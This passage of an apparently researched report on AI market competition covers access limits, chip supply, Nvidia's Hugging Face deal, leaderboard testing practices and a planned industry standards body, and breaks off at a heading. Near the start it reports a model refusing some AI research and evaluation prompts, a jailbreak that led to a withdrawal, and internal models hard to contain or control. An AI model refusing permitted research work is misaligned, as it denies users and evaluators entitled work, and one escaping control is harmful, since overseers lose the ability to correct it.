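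METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported refusals on some AI research tasks in the same month. METR does not sell a model, so refusing to help it gives no direct advantage over a competitor. The refusals therefore fit a restriction based on the subject of a request better than one aimed at particular companies. Such refusals also make outside checks harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that in June several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

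Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its June release because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Fable 5.1 was generally available by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A customer could challenge the June withdrawal under the Constitution because it was a government decision, unlike Anthropic's own limits on AI research.

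### Models for selected users or for staff only

Some developers restrict access to an entire model. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when it introduced the model in October 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

A developer may limit a release for ordinary reasons, such as having too few chips to serve everyone or wanting a small group to find faults first. But the selected users also get a head start over their competitors, and how much this helps them depends on what they may do with the model. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally allow customers to use preview models only for evaluation and testing, and forbid them to show the output to third parties. Google exempts some named models on one of its platforms and can permit other uses in writing. A customer bound by the general rule can learn from a new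 model early but can't sell anything made with it.

The list of selected users would be the best evidence of Google's motive. If Google were short of capacity, it might limit each customer's usage or admit people from a queue. If it wanted to find faults, it would choose users with varied needs, probably including some competitors. A list that left out every competitor, while Google put the model into its own products, would be much more suspicious.

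On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

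Anthropic's point helps separate the possible reasons for internal-only release. Keeping a model inside the company works well against misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal who wants help breaking into a bank. It works less well if the danger is that the model will escape control, because staff would still be running it. A developer worried about loss of control should therefore restrict its own use as well. If it kept using the model to write its commercial software and design its next models, its competitors would face products built with a tool they could not buy.

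Keeping a model internal could affect competition more than any contract clause. A rival that loses access to one public model can usually buy another, and it can study what the public models do. If a model is internal, the rival might not know which abilities it is missing. Customers would lose out too, though they might prefer to wait if the model really was too dangerous to release.

### Which laws could apply

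No US or EU law gives customers a general right to buy access to a model, and competition law rarely requires a single developer to sell access unless it dominates the market. Windsurf had better facts than most for a US claim, because Anthropic had already been selling to it and Windsurf was willing to keep paying. But Windsurf could use other models, and Anthropic could cite its shortage of capacity.

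If one developer became dominant in Europe, its API would closely resemble the platform in *Android Auto*, so the developer would have to justify refusing a competitor access. Proof of distillation or a real security risk might be enough, but a general wish not to help competitors would not be.

California contract law could also matter, because it governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms for most customers outside Europe. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts to the extent that they stop someone from carrying on a lawful business. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), however, the California Supreme Court held that the statute voids a restriction between businesses only if the restriction is unreasonable, which depends on its purpose and its effect on competition.

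A ban on distillation would probably survive that test, since it protects an investment and lets customers train models on other data. Anthropic's ban on competing products is easier to challenge because it covers products that involve no copying. Anthropic could reply that it limits only what customers do with Claude, and that they can build the same product with someone else's model. An arbitrator would probably have to decide between these arguments.

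The newer laws on AI deal mainly with safety and disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies building on their models what those models can and can't do. That would make it risky to weaken a model secretly, but it does not oblige a developer to remove the weakness or to sell the model. A developer that uses a model only for its own internal work may fall outside these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes a little further by requiring large frontier developers to report to the state on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives competitors no right to use the models.

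Lawmakers could also let developers choose their customers but regulate how they end a customer's access. A 2019 EU regulation did this for online marketplaces and app stores, which generally had to give a business 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before ending its access. The regulation probably doesn't cover an API that supplies answers to a software company. A similar rule for model developers that also covered large cuts in capacity would have given Windsurf 30 days to make other arrangements instead of fewer than five, and Anthropic could still have stopped selling to it.

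## Compute: cloud partnerships, chip supply and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Anthropic said it was short of computing capacity when it cut Windsurf's access to Claude. A company that trains its own model does not depend on another developer in that way, but it still needs chips. It may not get them in time even if no supplier refuses to sell to it.

### Kept out without a refusal

Suppose a start-up needs 2,000 chips for 90 days to train a model. At $3 per chip per hour, the job costs about $13 million, which the start-up has. The table shows five ordinary practices that could still stop the start-up from training the model.

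| Practice | What it does to the start-up | The supplier's business reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation queue: the supplier fills large, regular orders first | It waits nine months, while its competitors release newer models | Large orders are easier to plan for |
| Minimum commitment: the cloud provider rents this many chips only for three years, at $2 an hour | It must promise to pay about $105 million for a $13 million job | The provider has to recover the cost of a data centre |
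| Credits: the provider gives away $5 million of computing on its own service | It builds everything there and would have to move its data and rework its software to leave | Free use attracts customers |
| Exclusive capacity: another developer has reserved the whole data centre | It can't rent there at any price | The reservation helped pay for the building |
| Software: the start-up's code works on only one maker's chips | Another maker's chips are available but would take months of engineering to use | Specialised software gets more out of a chip |

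The software problem mostly concerns Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. For almost two decades, programmers have written for its chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform. Common AI tools now hide much of the difference between chips, but a company that has tuned its code for CUDA must redo some of that work to use a competing chip.

In the WhatsApp case, the European Commission could order Meta to suspend a clause, but none of these five practices needs a clause aimed at competitors. An investigator would have to check the supplier's order book to see whether customers who compete with it, or who buy from its competitors, wait longer than others who placed similar orders at the same time.

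The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on designs from Groq, a smaller chip company, according to a Chinese-language article by 鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. That would be tying, in which a seller makes the sale of one product depend on the purchase of another. Tying is generally illegal in the US when the seller has enough power in the first product's market to force the second purchase. A customer that turned down the networking equipment might still get every chip it ordered, but six months late, and the delay could do as much damage as a refusal to sell.

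The inquiry began under President Biden and also covers Nvidia's acquisitions and its stakes in other companies. 鲍 points out that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that France's competition authority has a separate case against Nvidia, which it described in July as almost complete.

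### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

Large developers avoid the queue by making long-term deals with cloud companies. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It sent orders to all five companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and each also developed its own AI models, as FTC technology staff noted.

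The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report published in redacted form, found that the cloud companies had received equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had also promised to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion on such terms and $3 billion comes back as payment for computing, it has gained both a stake in the developer and a very large customer.

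Staff saw three risks to competition:

- **Access to compute.** The partnerships could affect other companies' access to chips and skilled engineers. Capacity that a cloud company reserves for its partner is not available to anyone else.
- **Switching costs.** A developer that has promised to spend billions with one provider, and has adapted its software to that provider's chips, will find it expensive to leave.
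- **Sensitive information.** A cloud company can learn about its partner's technology and finances. This matters because it may be selling a competing model.

These were possible effects, and staff did not measure how often they occurred. The report does not assess whether anyone broke the law, and its views are those of the staff, not the commissioners. It also focused on two developers that had obtained enormous amounts of compute, so it is weak evidence about how many others went without. Answering that question would require the order books of several cloud companies and accounts from customers they turned away or kept waiting. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

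The partnerships have become much less exclusive since then. Within a week of the report, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon days later. Also in October, Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's chips. In November it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

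Both developers can now make suppliers compete for their business, so the staff's concern about switching costs is less serious for them. The concern about access has probably grown, because commitments of this size reserve a lot of capacity years ahead. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that preferential partnerships with leading chip and cloud suppliers may give a handful of companies a definitive advantage.

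### Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site where developers share open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. According to Nvidia's announcement, more than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face had earlier turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a dominant investor (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*).

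Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes that it is paying more for the site's position in open-source AI than for its present business. That position could be useful because Nvidia's largest customers are developing their own chips, as *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) explains. The millions of developers who run open models are potential buyers, and most of them can't design a chip.

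Nvidia has good reason to keep Hugging Face open to every model, since more and cheaper models increase demand for computing. It has much less reason to make those models run well on other companies' chips.

The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face would probably not count as an essential facility, because developers can publish models elsewhere. But section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a purchase if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the department does not have to show that the site is indispensable or wait for Nvidia to exclude anyone.

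*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that, as of 29 October, the US Justice Department had not publicly challenged Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face or issued a second request, a demand for documents that delays closing. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that regulators still had to clear the deal. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the recent turmoil in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan.

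Officials are also looking at Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq, which Nvidia did not structure as a purchase. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired the company's top executives. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether the deal was an attempt to get around antitrust law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal*, 2026).

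### Why Europe might miss the deal

Ten civil-society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate. They fear that open models, which could free Europe from dependence on a few model developers, will instead make it dependent on one chip maker. Bologa quotes them as saying that the case concerns "not only fair competition in AI, but Europe's strategic autonomy as well".

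The European Commission may have no automatic right to review the purchase. Under the main test in EU merger law, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million of turnover within the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €130 million. An alternative test lowers the figure to €100 million but adds conditions in at least three member states. Hugging Face would need to earn more than three-quarters of its revenue in the EU to exceed €100 million there. These thresholds measure sales, so they work badly for a site that most people use for free.

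A member state can still refer a smaller deal to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024, when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use their AI chips more efficiently. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, but Italy's competition authority used its power to call in deals below its national thresholds and then referred the case. The Commission concluded that the purchase raised no competition concerns, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

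Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that Italy's power is too loosely defined and that the referral conflicts with a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, according to the summary of its case on EUR-Lex. That ruling, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, stopped the Commission from accepting referrals from countries that could not review a deal under their own law. Italy could review this deal, but only because its authority chose to. An EU court is due to decide the case in December 2026.

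A win for Nvidia would weaken the most obvious route to a European review of the Hugging Face purchase, but some others would remain. Germany also has a deal-price threshold of €400 million, and Nvidia is paying about €11 billion. The German authority would still have to show that Hugging Face has substantial operations in Germany. According to France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), about ten European countries have some form of call-in power, and France is considering one.

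### What would make the neutrality pledge enforceable?

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". These promises are fairly specific, and Nvidia repeated a commitment to openness in a filing with the US securities regulator (Artificial Studio, 2026). But that filing mainly protects investors, and would give a competing chip maker such as AMD little basis to sue if Nvidia changed its mind in 2029.

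The promise not to *require* Nvidia's chips also allows favouring them. A site could let users choose between two chips on a model's page and list the faster one first.

| | Nvidia chip | Rival chip |
|---|---|---|
| Words per second | 100 | 80 |
| Rent per hour | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| Cost per million words | $11.11 | $9.72 |
| Position if the site sorts by speed | First | Second |
| Position if the site sorts by cost | Second | First |

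Either formula is a neutral rule. If users start 100,000 models a month and accept the first option for 70% of them, the choice of formula decides which chip 70,000 models run on. Sorting by popularity would look just as fair and would favour whichever chip was already most popular. Nvidia could also influence the speed measurements without changing the formula, by having Hugging Face's engineers tune new models for Nvidia's chips first.

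An enforceable pledge would therefore have to cover these choices. The terms below are one possible version.

| Subject | Weak promise | Term that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Users may choose any chip | The site selects no chip in advance |
| Ranking | The same formula applies to everyone | Nvidia publishes the formula, and an independent monitor approves changes and tests their effect |
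| New features | The site supports other chips | The site adds a rival's working code within 30 days, and its maker gets technical details as early as Nvidia's engineers do |
| Data | None in the announcement | Nvidia's chip business can't see which customers use rival chips |

The pledge would also need a fixed term, perhaps ten years, and penalties large enough to matter to Nvidia. The Justice Department could ask a court to make the pledge part of a settlement, so that breaking it would be contempt of court. Somebody would also have to keep monitoring Nvidia. A monitor could easily see a changed default, but it would be much harder to tell whether engineers were slow to fix a fault on AMD's chips because they were busy or because nobody at Nvidia wanted it fixed.

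Nvidia's past deals offer some evidence of how far to trust the promise. Nvidia made a similar promise in 2025 when it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on many supercomputers. Regulators could check whether that software has added support for competing chips as quickly since the purchase as it did before. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* cites another precedent, Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, but the FTC sued in 2021 to stop the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

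Delangue tells sceptics that unhappy users can copy Hugging Face's open-source code and develop their own version. SiliconANGLE calls this a stronger safeguard than any promise, because Nvidia paid for the community's trust and would lose it by favouring its own chips. It also reports that Nvidia argues open models run on widely used software that already supports every available chip.

This argument is persuasive for a blatant change, such as banning AMD's software from the site. It is less persuasive for a change to a sorting formula, because few people would move millions of models over that. noze notes that Hugging Face's software library has the site's address written in as the default source. A developer can easily change that address, but copying the code does not bring over the site's 18 million users.

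### Is supply widening?

This matters less if companies can get compute elsewhere. Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, argues that they increasingly can. It found many providers of compute for generative AI, fast-growing newcomers, buyers who use more than one supplier, and signs of falling prices. But its research dates from April to June 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic signed the contracts described above, and it acknowledges that conditions may differ between training a model and running one.

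Developers also have more chips to choose from. AMD has multibillion-dollar deals with AI developers and cloud companies, and Google designs its own processors with Broadcom. Anthropic's use of Google's chips is good evidence that a leading developer can do without Nvidia for much of its work. However, Anthropic had the engineers to adapt its software, and it had to buy from a company that sells a competing model. New cloud providers widen the choice less, since many, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out Nvidia's chips. They give the start-up more places to rent chips, but Nvidia still influences how long it waits at each one.

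Better methods can also reduce how many chips a company needs. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which used Nvidia chips, had cost about $5.6 million in chip time, far less than people expected for a model of that quality. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If a new method let the start-up do its job with 500 chips instead of 2,000, the start-up would need about $3 million instead of $13 million and could use a much smaller provider.

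Competitors with more chips can use the same method, so greater efficiency does not necessarily help the start-up catch up. It helps most when a company only needs a model good enough for a particular job, such as reading rental contracts. A company that wants to build the best general model and serve it to millions of people will still need a great deal of compute.

The price of a short rental would be a good test of whether supply is widening. If a newcomer can rent 2,000 recent chips for 90 days, starting next month and at close to the rate large customers pay, long contracts and queues are not keeping it out. Average prices can fall even if newcomers can't get such terms, because the average includes the discounts the largest developers negotiate.

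## Evaluation: unequal private testing on a public leaderboard

A company that has obtained the chips to train a model still has to persuade people the model is good. Many developers point to their rank on Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. In April 2025, researchers accused it of letting a few large developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. LMArena replied that every developer could do the same.

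### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the website chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the visitor has voted for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". This prevents visitors from voting for a model just because its name is famous.

Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one score and looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. If model A's score is D points above model B's, then, ignoring ties:

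Probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

The top models are very close together on this scale. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the model in first place won 58% of its votes against the model in 20th. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place, so a small error in a model's score can move it several places.

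Giving each model a single score is also a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

### Who got the tests and the data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the accusation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers. The paper disclosed that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

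LMArena left private tests out of the data it released. To find them, the researchers ran a script on the website from January to March 2025, collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard to Meta. They also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from a university. This method is rough, since a model can misidentify its developer, and 14 private models gave no usable answer. Meta's number may also be unusually high because it was about to release Llama 4.

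Developers also got very different amounts of data. In the table, the shares for OpenAI and Google overlap with the groups below them.

| Developer or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 downloadable models with restrictive licences | 29.7% |
| 41 models with fully open licences | 8.9% |

Part of the reason is how often the website showed each model. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while Reka, a start-up, peaked at 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual gap. OpenAI's peak came from a sample of 100 battles on the day after it launched GPT-4.5.

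By spring 2025, LMArena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others, a fairly modest difference.

A developer whose models appear more often gets more prompts to learn from. If it serves a model through its own API, it sees every prompt LMArena sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data. Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

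Singh and colleagues measured the value of this data by training three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the website.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
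| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. But another AI model, GPT-4o, judged these contests, and LMArena objected that a fixed test with no human voters cannot show a gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers answer that ArenaHard rankings correlate very closely with human votes, but that correlation comes from comparing different models and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps with such prompts, but weaker evidence of how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

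### The best of ten

The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

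Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300, and the measured scores have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, above the true score, so the developer publishes a score of around 1,315. A competitor with an equally good model and only one submission will average 1,300. Users would like the two models equally, but if places are 3 points apart, the first would rank about five places higher.

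For evenly matched models, s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes per variant, according to the study's appendix. An s of 10 therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess with 1,200 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points | 12.7 points |
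| 50 | 22.5 points | 14.3 points |

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 17.7 points. LMArena estimates about 11, so the two figures differ by only about 7 points.

New votes reduce the excess. If the developer releases the winning variant and it receives as many new votes as it did in testing, those votes will, on average, give it a score of 1,300. Pooling old and new votes halves the excess to about 8 points, and counting only the new ones removes it.

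Real variants usually differ in quality, which changes how to read the result. Let t be the standard deviation of their true scores. The best of ten will then measure about 1.54 × √(s² + t²) above the average variant, and on average a share of t²/(s² + t²) of that lead is real. With s = 10:

| Real spread between variants (t) | Measured lead of the best | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
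| 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |

When the variants differ a lot, most of the lead is real, at least in the eyes of the people who vote on this website, and new votes will not remove it. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead bias, which goes too far. Their simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants also depends on the spread they assumed. (Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which is hard to square with this.)

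But unequal access matters more when the differences between variants are real. A developer with one submission misses the chance to find a variant that is 27 points better, and its competitor's advantage will last.

### Was the rule the same for everyone?

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism. It argues that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models, putting their share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out models with restrictive licences. The two groups of open models in the researchers' own data add up to 38.6%.

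LMArena traces its testing policy to a post of 1 March 2024, in which LMSYS (2024), the group then running the website, announced that it worked with "open-source and commercial model providers" on preview testing. But in its reply LMArena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that everyone may test several variants. This suggests that the rule had not been clear before, so small labs may not have known they had this option. The researchers learned of the practice only after complaining to LMArena in November 2024.

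LMArena also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the researchers had submitted private variants for their study and Cohere had never tested any before then.

As LMArena describes it, the rule was neutral. It excluded nobody, but it most helped developers that knew about it and could afford to build dozens of variants.

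### What Arena changed

Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry had already led LMArena to make one change. The entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", as an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025) put it, and differed from the version that people could download. LMArena thought that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's policy in late 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score published just before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

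The table compares that policy with the study's recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted. Arena sends the results privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant. |
| Set a public limit, such as three private variants at a time | No number. Only Arena's capacity limits the tests. |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
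| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena now also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". Its 2025 plan covered only developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, but set the threshold at 2,000 votes. The newer rule covers more models but is harder for an outsider to check because it doesn't specify a number.

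New votes correct for lucky scores if Arena gives them enough weight, but they don't help a developer that had the resources to test only one variant. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the developer, so developers that run more tests get more data.

The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) cited showing new and leading models more often as an example of Arena's adjustments. The later version omits this example, which makes the practice harder to monitor.

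Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which each developer must rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models concerned get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies and ranks copy X first. If X scores 1,052 and the other copy 1,069, both get 1,052. If the scores are reversed, X keeps its 1,069. The developer's best result is X's score in both cases, so the second copy gives it no extra chance at a high score. The proposal assumes that every submitted model is public, so Arena would also have to apply it to private variants.

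### What a high rank is worth

Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025) that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Rankings based on votes have become more useful since then because many fixed benchmarks are saturated. When several models score close to the maximum, a test can't separate them, but people can still prefer one answer to another. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) also reports that developers have found their models scoring high on benchmarks without the ability those scores imply.

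Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 by selling detailed performance analysis to model developers and other companies, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Because some of its customers are companies that it ranks, Arena has a reason to please them. It also has a reason to stay credible, since developers gain little from a score that nobody trusts. Records showing whether paying developers get more private tests than others would help settle which reason is stronger.

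A high rank probably matters most to a developer that buyers have never heard of. It matters less to a company choosing a model for a particular job, and IT之家 reports that such companies now want more than standard scores. A buyer who picks the model in 20th place also loses little if users prefer the top model to it only 58% of the time.

A low rank does not stop anyone from selling a model, but losing access to chips or an API can. Arena's ranking also involves no refusal to supply like the one alleged in *Radiant Burners*. Failing certification could do more damage than a low rank if buyers or regulators required it.

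### Access for independent evaluators

Singh and colleagues could study the leaderboard closely because Cohere had models on it. Researchers who want to test a model itself usually depend on its developer. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which many safety tests involve. Clauses against building competing models may also worry a university group that trains its own.

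A developer's automated systems may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker, and a suspended account can end a study halfway through. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films. A researcher who fears a ban may avoid the most revealing tests or keep quiet about the results.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, who later worked on the leaderboard study, and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for such research. Developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other outside bodies could vet the researchers, so that developers could not admit only friendly ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes a similar promise not to take legal action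 against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions.

An attacker could pose as a researcher. Vetting reduces that risk but slows the research. A safe harbour also would not have helped the organisations whose prompts Claude Fable 5 refused, because their accounts still worked. They needed a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

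## Certification: the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could set the standards for a safety certificate. Such a certificate could matter more to a developer than its rank on Arena. All three companies sell frontier models, so they would be writing a test for their competitors.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

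On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body, modelled on FINRA, that would vet frontier models before release. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, quotes Hassabis as expecting most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough compute for large tests.

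FINRA's members fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The three companies at first wanted government oversight too, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it lacked support inside the Trump administration. A Chinese-language article by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since those objections may have led officials to back away.

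According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by early 2027. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

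The White House has meanwhile encouraged another form of self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, a private body that decides who qualifies as an auditor could become much more powerful without changing its own rules.

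### What the Authority would do

Most of what is public about the Authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The table combines 李's and Stan's accounts.

| Subject | Reported plan | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Support tests by outside parties | Whether the Authority also runs tests itself |
| Rules | Set standards for reporting incidents, for keeping safety promises that developers have already made, and for qualifying as an auditor | How it would enforce them |
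| Coverage | Write the criteria for which models need assessment | Who may join and who has to take part |
| Leadership | Appoint a chief executive, a chair and scientific advisers | Who gets the jobs |

The US Commerce Department already tests some frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. They have not settled how CAISI and the planned standards body would divide the work.

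Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so they avoid the cost for now. The Authority's standards could apply to them once their models are capable enough, and they would then face rules their competitors had already written. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this, especially for open-source developers.

The reported candidates for leadership include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Two possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Barnes could help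 write the qualifications that METR has to meet, and Christiano has a tie to OpenAI, one of the founders. It will be hard to find experts without such ties in a field this small.

### The dispute over pacing

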